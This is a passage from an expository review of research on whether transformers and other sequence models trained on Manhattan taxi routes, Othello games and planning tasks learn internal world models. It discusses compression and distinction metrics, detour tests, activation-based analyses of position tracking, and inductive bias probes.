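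Compression is also a strict measure, because a pair fails if any one of its sampled continuations fails. If every continuation had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail within 30 samples. A score of 0.50 may therefore come from a fairly low error rate. A low error rate doesn't explain the shortest-path model's score, which fell only from 0.14 to 0.10 when Vafa and colleagues raised the number of samples from 10 to 30. If all pairs had the same failure rate, the score would have fallen below 0.003. Most of the model's pairs must therefore fail very easily, and a few must pass reliably.

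Compression also depends on the length of the continuations. For the random-walk model, it is 100 per cent when the test covers only one token and falls to about 50 per cent with complete routes. Distinction recall covers at most five tokens, so comparing it with compression on complete routes is uneven. The model may treat two histories alike at first and go wrong only many turns later.

### Drawing the map

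Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a street map consistent with a model's routes. They picked 6,400 random pairs of intersections and sampled a route for each from the random-walk model. About 20 per cent of the routes were invalid, far more than in the earlier test, because these pairs weren't distributed like those in the training data.

Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and follows each route turn by turn. It adds the real street to the map if the turn matches one, and otherwise adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets the route continue longest without another error. The algorithm allows no more than four exits per intersection, no two exits in the same direction, and no street spanning more than half a mile. Loosening these limits did not produce a coherent map.

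The resulting map looks little like Manhattan. It includes streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes into the map. This is more than the number of invalid routes, so some valid ones must also have failed, presumably because false streets had used up the exits those routes needed.

A model with a perfect map could still make occasional random errors, and even a few might make the map drawn from its routes look strange. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took a set of valid routes and changed the label of a random turn in some of them, so that the share of faulty routes matched the model's. The map drawn from the whole set was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are unlike isolated random ones.

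But the control doesn't rule out that the model has an accurate map and loses track of its position. After a changed label, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so one short false street is often enough to repair it. If the model lost its position, its later turns would fit some other part of the city, and the algorithm would have to add stranger streets. The drawing alone doesn't show whether the model has a false map or loses its position, but Beckmann and colleagues later argued from the model's activations that it loses its position.

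### Detours

A driver who knows the city can find another way when a road is closed. To test whether the models can, Vafa and colleagues had each model take its most probable turn at each step, but sometimes replaced that turn with a detour. A random detour is any legal turn, chosen at random, and an adversarial detour is the legal turn to which the model gives the lowest probability. Every detour left at least one way to reach the destination within the maximum length. The table gives the share of routes that were valid, by the probability of a detour at each step.

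| Training set | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
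| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A single detour usually seems to be enough to make the shortest-path model fail. Its test routes average about 39 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of the routes should include one, and about a third failed. The model had probably never seen a history that wasn't a shortest path, and had not learned to start again from wherever the taxi was.

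The random-walk model performs well until half the turns are forced. Its failures when 75 per cent are forced are harder to interpret, because a valid route has to reach the destination as well as obey the map. Random walks contain few examples of efficient driving, so a model trained on them could represent every street correctly and still fail to reach the destination in time after dozens of forced turns.

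### Random and purposeful training data

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. To test compression, they simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that at least two of the games had reached.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
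| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.98 is strong evidence that the network trained on random games treats different move orders alike. The 30 sampled continuations run to the end of the game, so even a small effect of the earlier moves would have had many chances to appear. However, two random games seldom share a board after the first few moves, so the histories in this test must nearly all have been short openings. The test doesn't show whether the network would treat two different 40-move histories of the same board alike.

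Detours had a similar effect to the one in Manhattan. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the moves with random legal ones, 97 per cent of games were valid for the network trained on random games, but only 5 per cent for the network trained on championship games. Without detours, both scored 100 per cent. The championship network's perfect score may mean little. If it always plays its top move from the starting position, it plays the same game every time and needs to know only that game.

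Random data could help because it includes many different histories that lead to the same state, and because it shows legal moves that no sensible player or driver would choose. The Othello comparison is weak evidence that it helps, because the two collections of games differ so much in size. The taxi models provide a better comparison. The noisy-path and random-walk models have the same size and design, but the noisy-path model did far worse on every score, even though it processed about 8.4 billion tokens over its five passes, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. The random-walk set contained about three times as many different routes, but this seems unlikely to explain why distinction recall was 1.00 for the random-walk model and only 0.24 for the noisy-path model.

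Balogh and Jelasity report an apparent exception in chess, where their strongest adversary had less success against models trained on good games. However, they test only the move a model chooses, whereas distinction recall also covers legal moves it would never choose. Their results also depend on the opponent. Against the friendly player, whose moves come from the model itself, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games failed in 17.2 per cent of games, compared with 19.0 per cent for the model trained on Stockfish games and 28.7 per cent for the one trained on Lichess games. Some of these failures are probably false endings, so it remains unclear which data are better for learning the rules.

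### How much depends on the threshold

Balogh and Jelasity object that the probability threshold is ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other thresholds, using fewer samples. The table gives the results for the random-walk taxi model.

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
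| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A lower threshold makes the model accept more turns, so it is less likely to accept a turn after one route and reject it after another route to the same state. If the threshold is too low, the model accepts illegal turns and no longer distinguishes between different states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold because none gives it good scores on all three measures.

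That is a strict reading of the table. With a threshold of 0.0001, the model scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, which is imperfect but hardly "very far" from the true map, as the paper describes it. The scores are similar (0.73, 1.00 and 1.00) if the model instead accepts the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds 0.999. The shortest-path model, by contrast, does not exceed 0.30 on distinction recall at any of the four thresholds. The ranking of the training sets is therefore much more reliable than any absolute score.

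The choice of threshold probably matters less for Othello-GPT. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so a good predictor gives each one a probability well above 0.01 and gives illegal moves a probability near zero. In the taxi data, the destination makes some turns much more likely than others. A legal turn can then have a probability close to the threshold, where a small difference in that probability between two histories can cause a failure. This may be one reason Othello-GPT scores 0.98 on compression and the random-walk model only 0.50.

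### Longer training and other objectives

The random-walk model may also have been undertrained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same routes for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Their networks have 48 layers but only 88 million parameters. They also tested only destinations within 50 moves, so that a failure to plan a long route would not be counted as a failure to learn the map.

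Compression was 0.65 with ordinary next-token training, compared with 0.50 in the original study. When random detours were made at 75 per cent of the turns, 85 per cent of routes were valid, compared with 74 per cent in the original. The longer training, the new design or the easier destinations could have caused the improvement.

Teoh and colleagues also compared four training objectives under the same conditions. Two of them add the prediction of several future tokens, either separately or jointly. Their own method, called next-latent prediction, adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next activations from its current activations and the next token, much like the transition function of an automaton. Training the two together pushes the transformer to put everything relevant about the past into its latest activations. Ordinary training doesn't, because the transformer can always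 use attention to look up earlier tokens.

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction gave the best compression, though the gain over ordinary training was modest. More surprisingly, joint prediction halved the compression score without making the model worse at detours. Vafa and colleagues had cited the agreement between their scores and the detour results as evidence that the scores measure something useful, but that agreement came mainly from the contrast between the random-walk model and two much weaker ones. Among models that all do fairly well, compression appears to predict detour performance poorly.

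### Worlds where the scores apply

Like the earlier tests, these scores work only where the rules are fully known. Researchers must also be able to produce two histories that lead to the same chosen state, and to list the continuations that distinguish that state from another.

The definitions also require a finite automaton. Balogh and Jelasity's search for illegal moves requires only a way to check whether a move is legal, so it also works for worlds with unlimited memory, such as a language of nested brackets. Vafa and colleagues suspect that compression and distinction would extend to richer worlds, but they leave this to future work. Chance would be one obstacle, because if the same move can have different results, a sequence of moves may not determine the state. Two histories could then allow the same continuations but with very different probabilities. Comparing only which continuations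 the model accepts would miss that difference, so the scores would have to compare probabilities instead.

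## Does a failed behavioural test show that the internal map is missing?

The behavioural tests left open whether the random-walk model has a false map of Manhattan or has an accurate one but loses track of the taxi's position. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's activations to find out. They conclude that its map is highly accurate and that it makes most of its illegal moves when its record of the taxi's position becomes weak and noisy.

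### Finding the taxi's position

The random-walk model uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. To find out how it represents an intersection v, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its activations over many moments when the taxi was there. They then subtracted the overall average, which leaves a direction for that intersection:

u_v = c_v − c̄

c_v is the average for the intersection and c̄ is the overall average. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 this was right 99.7 per cent of the time, slightly better than a trained linear probe (98.1 per cent). The method identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections correctly on at least 90 per cent of visits.

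This agrees with the probe accuracy of 99 per cent that Vafa and colleagues had reported for the same model. The new evidence comes from an edit that "teleports" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one block south of its destination, so the model should predict N. Another intersection, T, is one block west of the destination, so from there the right move is E. The edit replaces X with T in the activations h at layer 11:

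h′ = h + 1.5·u_T − 1.5·u_X

The edit succeeds if the model's most probable next token changes to E. Beckmann and colleagues tried this in 24,877 scenes covering 4,202 intersections. For 94.0 per cent of the intersections, the edit succeeded in more than half of the scenes. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0 to 56.9 per cent. In a sample of 200 scenes, the success rate was 93.0 per cent with this edit, 8.0 per cent with an edit that used the directions of random intersections, and zero with no edit.

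The right move depends on both the edited position and the unedited destination, so the model must combine the two. But the test only covers scenes in which the taxi has made one move and is one block from its destination, so success doesn't show that the model uses its position as reliably late in a long ride.

### Where the streets lead

A map also has to show how the intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues first applied the model's final output step directly to each intersection's average activations at layer 31. They counted a move as legal if its probability was above 1 per cent. This gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections, compared with 9.6 per cent for always guessing the most common set. The model therefore represents which ways a taxi can leave an intersection, but this result doesn't show whether it represents where each street leads.

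They tested that in two ways. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight directions of travel. Each probe used the activations during a ride to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by moving in that direction. At intersections they had left out of the probes' training, the probes predicted the correct intersection out of 4,516 candidates 89.2 per cent of the time.

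The steering test inserted an intersection's direction into averaged activations, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

The steering test comes closer to testing the transition function, because the model itself has to produce the next position. By contrast, a probe that has learned what "one block north" looks like elsewhere might partly infer the next intersection from geography, because the intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly.

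The choice of test matters because probing and steering give conflicting results for other models. For a smaller model that Teoh and colleagues trained with next-latent prediction, the probes were right 94.8 per cent of the time, but steering put the correct intersection in the top five for only 17.5 per cent of streets. Beckmann and colleagues also retrained a small model with ordinary next-token prediction and tested it during training. Between steps 30,000 and 300,000, probe accuracy rose from 72.4 to 82.6 per cent, while the top-five steering score fell from 59.3 to 32.2 per cent.

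They prefer the probing test, partly because its results fit better with the assumption that the model's record of the streets improves with training, which is somewhat circular. They also offer a better reason, suggesting that steering is too artificial because it gives the model only one earlier position to work from. The evidence about streets is strongest for the large random-walk model, because both tests give good results for it.

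### Keeping track and heading for the goal

The model computes its current position from the positions it recorded at earlier moves, rather than afresh from the whole list of moves. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those records in rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Accuracy was 60.0 per cent when they kept only the most recent record and 91.7 per cent when they kept the last six. Erasing information about the earlier moves themselves barely changed accuracy.

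To choose among the legal moves, the model uses what the researchers call a goal compass. This is a plane in the space of activations in which the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set the angle themselves, the taxi drove roughly in that direction. When they removed the plane, at least 99.5 per cent of moves were still legal, but the success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random plane had no effect.

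A model can therefore follow the streets correctly and still fail the detour test, which also requires it to arrive.

### How an accurate map can produce an illegal move

The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Such a space has at most 1,600 perpendicular directions, so the intersections' directions have to overlap. Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and the features then interfere with each other to some extent. The directions here overlap more than they need to, since 244 dimensions contain 90 per cent of the variation among them. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

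A little algebra shows why this is risky. Let a be the strength of the signal for the true intersection T, and let r be the rest of the activations, which is perpendicular to u_T. With directions scaled to length one, the true intersection scores a. Another intersection n, at an angle θ to the true one, scores

a·cos θ + r·u_n.

The wrong intersection therefore scores higher whenever

r·u_n > a(1 − cos θ).

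When the signal is weaker, it takes less noise to cause a mistake. For example, an intersection with cos θ = 0.38 needs a noise component of about 316 to win at a signal strength of 509, but only about 151 at a strength of 244.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal tends to be weaker when the destination is far away or the route is unlikely, and that noise grows as the ride gets longer. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from routes that combine these difficulties. The routes connect random pairs of intersections a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model also takes roundabout routes, like those it was trained on, so it is often still far from the destination after many moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1 per cent of states on ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent on these harder rides, where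 they account for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves.

A composite ride, built from median figures, illustrates a common kind of failure called a "fatal slip". A taxi sets out for a destination 32 moves away, and after 70 moves it still has 25 to go. The model has tracked the taxi's position correctly for almost the whole ride, but the signal has dropped to 244. Noise then raises the score of an intersection in another part of Manhattan, with a cosine of 0.38 to the true one, above all the others. Only a third of the legal moves there are also legal at the taxi's real position. Suppose the wrong intersection has exits to the north, east and west, and the real one only to the north and south. If the destination lies to the east, the compass and the wrong intersection both make E more likely, so the model outputs E even though the real intersection has no street in that direction.

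Several edits support this account. In fatal slips, removing the wrong intersection's activation reduced the probability of illegal moves by 55 per cent, and clearing all the noise in the position signal reduced it by 80 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues also caused the mistake by adding the direction of a wrong intersection in 400 states where the model had its position right. At the highest strength, this made the top move illegal in 48 per cent of cases, and the new move was legal at the wrong intersection. Random directions of the same strength did so in 12 per cent.

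Fatal slips account for 25 per cent of the 1,681 illegal moves studied. In another 24 per cent, the true intersection still scores highest, but other active intersections make an illegal move more likely. In 29 per cent, the signal is so weak that the top-scoring intersection has almost nothing in common with the true one. Another 16 per cent occur late in long rides, when a signal to give up is active and the position is noisy. Most of the rest are very improbable moves drawn by chance.

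The paper's abstract attributes the failures to interference between overlapping intersections. That explanation fits about half of the illegal moves well. A weak or noisy position signal also fits most of the others, but this broader explanation gives less detail about why the signal fails.

### Why most slips do no harm

On these difficult rides, the wrong intersection scores highest at 1.52 per cent of moves, yet only 8.5 per cent of the rides include an illegal move. One reason is that intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. For 61 per cent of intersections, the one with the most similar direction has exactly the same legal moves. Two randomly chosen intersections would match less than 10 per cent of the time.

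The intersections that are easiest to confuse are therefore often the ones where confusion matters least. In a typical harmless slip, the wrong intersection has a cosine similarity of 0.65 to the true one and allows all the same moves, so the model still makes a legal move. The positions it recorded earlier help it recover, which it does within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

The grouping seems to be left over from early training. In the small retrained model, after 3,000 of 300,000 steps, the activations gave the exact legal moves for 98 per cent of intersections, but only 22 per cent of intersections could be told apart reliably. By the end of training, 99.6 per cent could be told apart reliably, and the grouping had loosened slightly. Learning which moves are legal immediately improves a model's next-token predictions. Distinguishing two corners with the same exits helps less,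 until the model can use the distinction to predict later moves.

### The original tests again

A compression score of about 0.5 seemed to show that, for half of all states, the model fails to recognise that two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from this test, including 94 that failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection.

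They argue that the problem starts later, during the continuations. To test this, they took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination, so that the taxi had further to go from the same place.

| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
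| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

Both routes still gave the correct intersection in 419 of the 420 cases. The continuations in the last three rows are about equally long, so length alone can't explain the falling scores. The distance to the destination matters more, as the account of the weakening signal predicts.

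This is strong evidence against the usual reading of a low compression score. The score can also mislead in the other direction. After 200 training steps, the small model scored 0.40 on compression, although only 1.8 per cent of its rides avoided illegal moves. Two histories can get the same score because the model makes the same mistakes after both.

Detours cause similar problems. A single forced turn doesn't noticeably disturb the position signal. But adversarial detours keep pushing the taxi away from its destination, and the signal weakens as the ride gets longer and less like the training routes.

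Finally, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the correct intersection to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, compression from 0.524 to 0.691, and success with adversarial detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

These repairs use the taxi's true position, which the researchers compute from the real map, so they show that the model can do better when it is told where it is, not that it could correct itself. The added direction also favours the moves that are legal at that intersection, which gives the model part of the answer. More than a quarter of the detour rides and nearly a third of the compression pairs still fail. The repair removes about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves but only about a quarter of the detour failures, so loss of position probably doesn't fully explain them.

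### Models with poor maps

The same methods give very different results for the models trained on shortest paths. In the table, an intersection counts as decoded if the averages identify it on at least 90 per cent of visits. The detours are adversarial and have a 75 per cent chance of occurring at each move. The two small models are the ones Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the random walks.

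| Model | Intersections decoded | Next intersection, by probe | Exact legal moves | Rides without an illegal move | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
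| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

For the two shortest-path models, the behavioural tests correctly suggested that something is missing inside. Both have a working goal compass, which may be most of what they need on familiar routes. But how often the intersection can be decoded depends on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a linear probe identified the position 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for the averages. Teleporting the taxi succeeded 20.5 per cent of the time with the probe's directions and 35.5 per cent with the averages. The position may be present in a form that the rest of the network hardly uses, or the probe may be assembling it from scattered information.

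Among the random-walk models, the large one makes the most mistakes, even though its map looks about as good as the others' maps. It also loses track of its position more often, on 1.52 per cent of moves, compared with 0.56 and 0.24 per cent for the small models. This supports the distinction between having a map and keeping track of position on it. A high decoding score is therefore a poor guide to which of several good models will drive best.

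### Which kind of evidence should count?

Vafa and colleagues define recovery by behaviour. Whatever its activations contain, the random-walk model still fails by that definition because it accepts continuations that no taxi could follow. The two groups disagree about whether the model's underlying map is also incoherent. Vafa and colleagues' control with random wrong labels doesn't settle this because, unlike random errors, errors from losing track of the taxi's position depend on where the taxi is and how far it has driven. Redrawing the map from rides with the position signal reinforced would be a more direct test.

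Beckmann and Queloz had already argued in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that findings about internal mechanisms make it hard to describe language models as mere imitators. There is strong evidence that the random-walk model has a good map, but "highly faithful" is easier to defend as a description of the map's intersections and legal moves than of where every street leads.

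Someone who wants directions sees only the illegal turn, which is equally useless whether the model has a false map or has lost track of its position. The cause matters to someone trying to fix the model. If the map is sound, training on more long rides with distant destinations should remove many of the errors, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest. If that training failed, their explanation would look much weaker.

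### Language models trained to plan

Internal and behavioural measures can also disagree because of what the training data reward. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) further trained Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, on written plans from two small worlds, one in which an arm stacks blocks and one in which aeroplanes deliver packages. The model had already learned from large amounts of text and code, so it isn't strictly a single-task model.

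Three versions of the model each learned from a different kind of plan: random walks, random walks that never return to an earlier state, and efficient plans from a conventional planning program. All three produced valid plans for at least 97 per cent of new problems of the sizes seen in training.

Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step and added every possible next action in turn, valid or not. Linear probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all three versions. For the behavioural test, they checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher average log probability per token than every invalid one.

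| Training plans | Success with blocks | Success with deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 33% |
| Efficient plans | 9% | 4% |

The model trained on efficient plans may have scored low even though it can tell which actions are valid. Efficient plans never include valid but pointless actions, so training on them doesn't teach the model to rank such actions above impossible ones. Similarly, training a chess model on good games doesn't teach it to rank legal blunders above illegal moves.

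The near-perfect probe scores have limits too. The probes were much less accurate at reading which block was on top of which, even though the validity of some actions depends on this. Emami and colleagues suggest that this may be because few statements of the form "block A is on block B" are true at any one time, which makes the probes harder to train. They also analysed only plans in which every action was valid, so they may have missed cases where the model's record of the state fails.

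Neither measure predicted how well the models would handle larger problems. With six to ten blocks instead of three to five, the version trained on ordinary random walks reached none of the goals, although it had ranked actions best on familiar problems. The version trained on walks without returns reached 53 per cent of the goals with six blocks and none with ten. The validity probes remained accurate for all three versions. Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations, so the models may encode whether an action is valid without using that information to choose one.

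## Does what was learned carry over to new questions about the same world?

Emami and colleagues gave their planners larger problems, but the task stayed the same. We might also expect a model that has learned how its world works to help with other tasks in that world. For example, a network that keeps track of the Othello board to predict moves should need few examples to learn which player has more discs. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues test this idea with what they call an inductive bias probe. They train the model further on a small set of new labels, then examine how it labels the remaining inputs.

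A few labelled examples don't determine the labels of all other inputs, so any learner has to fill in the rest. The no-free-lunch theorem is, roughly, that no way of doing this beats any other on average over all possible functions. Each learner therefore does well on some functions and badly on others, and its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose. A world model also restricts the possible functions to those that depend on the state. Vafa and colleagues reason that if a model has learned the world, it should tend to choose functions of that kind.

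### Random labels for states

The probe first labels each state 0 or 1 with equal probability. On the walker's line, positions 2 and 5 might get a 1 and the other three a 0. Each sequence takes the label of the state it leads to, so "R, stay" and "stay, R" both get a 1. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tune the trained model on 100 labelled sequences, updating all of its parameters, and have it label a fixed set of other sequences. They repeat this for 100 sets of random labels, each time with a fresh copy of the trained model.

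They don't measure accuracy, because the right answer may be open. If no example leads to position 4, for instance, either label for position 4 is acceptable, as long as every route there gets the same one. They therefore compare pairs of sequences. Let φ(x) be the state that the sequence x leads to, and m_D(x) the label that the model gives x after fine-tuning on the dataset D. Over random datasets and random pairs of sequences, the two scores are

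R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often the model's predictions agree on sequences that share a state. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is how often its predictions disagree on sequences in different states. These metrics resemble compression and distinction, but they measure what the model learns next rather than which continuations it already accepts.

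A learner whose predictions depend only on the state has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only about 0.5, because two different states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The formulas 2·R-IB − 1 and 2·D-IB would do this, and the table applies them to four hypothetical learners, each fine-tuned four times. The sequences "R, stay" and "stay, R" lead to position 2, and "R, R" leads to position 3.

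| The learner labels by | "R, stay" | "stay, R" | "R, R" | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| legal next tokens | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| last token | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| nothing in particular | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

It is easy to score well on either measure alone. The second learner has a perfect R-IB even though it treats positions 2 and 3 as one place, and the last learner has a perfect D-IB even though it labels sequences arbitrarily. A high D-IB therefore means little unless R-IB is high too.

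### Five kinds of network

Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs. An RNN, or recurrent network, reads one token at a time and updates a running summary of fixed size. An LSTM is a recurrent network with extra controls on what the summary keeps. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs, called state-space models, that also carry a running summary. The fifth is a transformer. For comparison, they also fine-tuned an untrained copy of each network, starting from random parameters. These are the scores for the line with five positions:

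| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

Next-token training raised R-IB for every network, so some of what they learned carried over. If the rescaling is the one above, the trained transformer gave the same label to two routes to the same position about 74 per cent of the time, up from 63 per cent. Its D-IB fell, but the drop is small enough to be noise. All the networks scored higher on shorter lines, and the transformer consistently did worst.

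These are poor scores for such a simple world. A hundred random examples should include about 15 for each end of the line and more for each position in between, so a learner that relied on position would have nearly all the information it needed. The transformer may score lower than the other networks because it can look up earlier tokens and so has less need to keep the position in its latest activations.

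For Othello, the state is the whole board. In randomly chosen games, two sequences almost never share a board unless one is a reordering of the other, so a network could do well by recognising reorderings. Vafa and colleagues avoided this by using 210 openings of ten moves that are all reorderings of one another. The probe therefore covers only the start of the game, and only one family of openings. The scores after training were:

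| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Top prediction legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.632 | 0.797 | 99.2% |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 99.6% |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 99.9% |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 99.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 99.9% |

The transformer has the highest R-IB, but this does not come from learning Othello, since the untrained transformer scored 0.708. Training lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. In an earlier version of the paper, whose networks broke the rules more often, training raised R-IB for all four other designs, for example from 0.240 to 0.558 for the RNN, but lowered D-IB for all five designs, including the transformer.

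The fall in D-IB is weak evidence that the networks do not use the board. Untrained networks can get a high D-IB by labelling almost arbitrarily. The 100 examples may leave some boards without a label, and a network that represented the board perfectly might give all of those boards the same default answer. If a network represents the board square by square, two boards that differ by one disc will produce similar activations and probably get the same label.

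None of this would make a network give different labels to the same board reached in two ways, so R-IB is the more informative score. R-IB fell when Vafa and colleagues used more examples, which should not happen if a network bases its labels on the board. With 10 labelled sequences, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363, because it gave most sequences the same label. With 500, it had an R-IB of 0.578 and a D-IB of 0.853. The other four networks changed in the same direction. Because the scores depend on the number of examples, no single score is enough to describe a network.

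### Who has more discs?

Random labels are an odd thing to learn, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks for 5,000 steps on each of three ordinary questions about the board. After every move, the network had to predict whether there were more black or white discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, or whether Black had more discs along the edges. The table gives accuracy without and with earlier training on Othello moves.

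| Network | More black or white | Top or bottom half | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5% → 79.2% | 80.6% → 85.6% | 81.6% → 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6% → 90.1% | 86.4% → 92.7% | 95.3% → 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4% → 95.6% | 85.5% → 96.5% | 96.7% → 99.6% |
| Mamba | 81.6% → 93.7% | 88.8% → 93.1% | 95.2% → 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1% → 97.0% | 89.1% → 97.6% | 96.9% → 99.5% |

Learning to predict moves helped every network with every question. It cut the transformer's errors on the first question from 24.6 to 4.4 per cent, although it had not raised the transformer's R-IB.

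Vafa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into one ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report that its correlations with accuracy on the three questions are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without saying whether these are positive or negative. Recalculating them from the paper's tables gives the same sizes with a minus sign, so networks with better ratios tended to be less accurate. For example, the transformer's ratio fell from about 4.5 before training on Othello to 1.9 after it, while its accuracy rose on all three questions.

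The ratio causes part of the problem because it becomes very large when D-IB is close to 1, as it can be for a network that labels arbitrarily. Among just the five trained networks, the correlations are still about −0.6 to −0.7, but they depend mostly on the RNN, and five networks are too few to support a conclusion either way. The results therefore don't show that the probe predicts how well a model will learn new tasks.

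The probe and the three questions may give different results because a record of who owns each square could help a great deal with the questions but hardly at all with the probe. A network with that record can easily answer each question by adding up discs. The probe's random labels are each assigned to a whole board, and no sum over squares will give the label.

### Grouping states by their legal moves

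If the networks don't use the state when they learn something new, Vafa and colleagues suggest that they use the next-token partition, which groups states that have the same legal next tokens. On the line, this partition has three groups: position 1, position 5, and positions 2, 3 and 4 together. In Othello, it groups boards that differ in some discs but allow the same moves. The idea is plausible because next-token training directly rewards a network for predicting legal moves.

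The first evidence comes from networks fine-tuned to output the whole board. The Mamba models often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one. The models seem to have kept just enough of the board to find the legal moves. The match could also happen by chance, since a board with one or two wrong discs may well have the same legal moves. Comparing these boards with ones that contain the same number of random errors would show whether the moves match more often than chance would produce.

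The second piece of evidence comes from splitting D-IB in two. Let q(x) be the set of legal next tokens after x. One new score covers only pairs in different states with the same legal tokens, and the other covers only pairs with different legal tokens:

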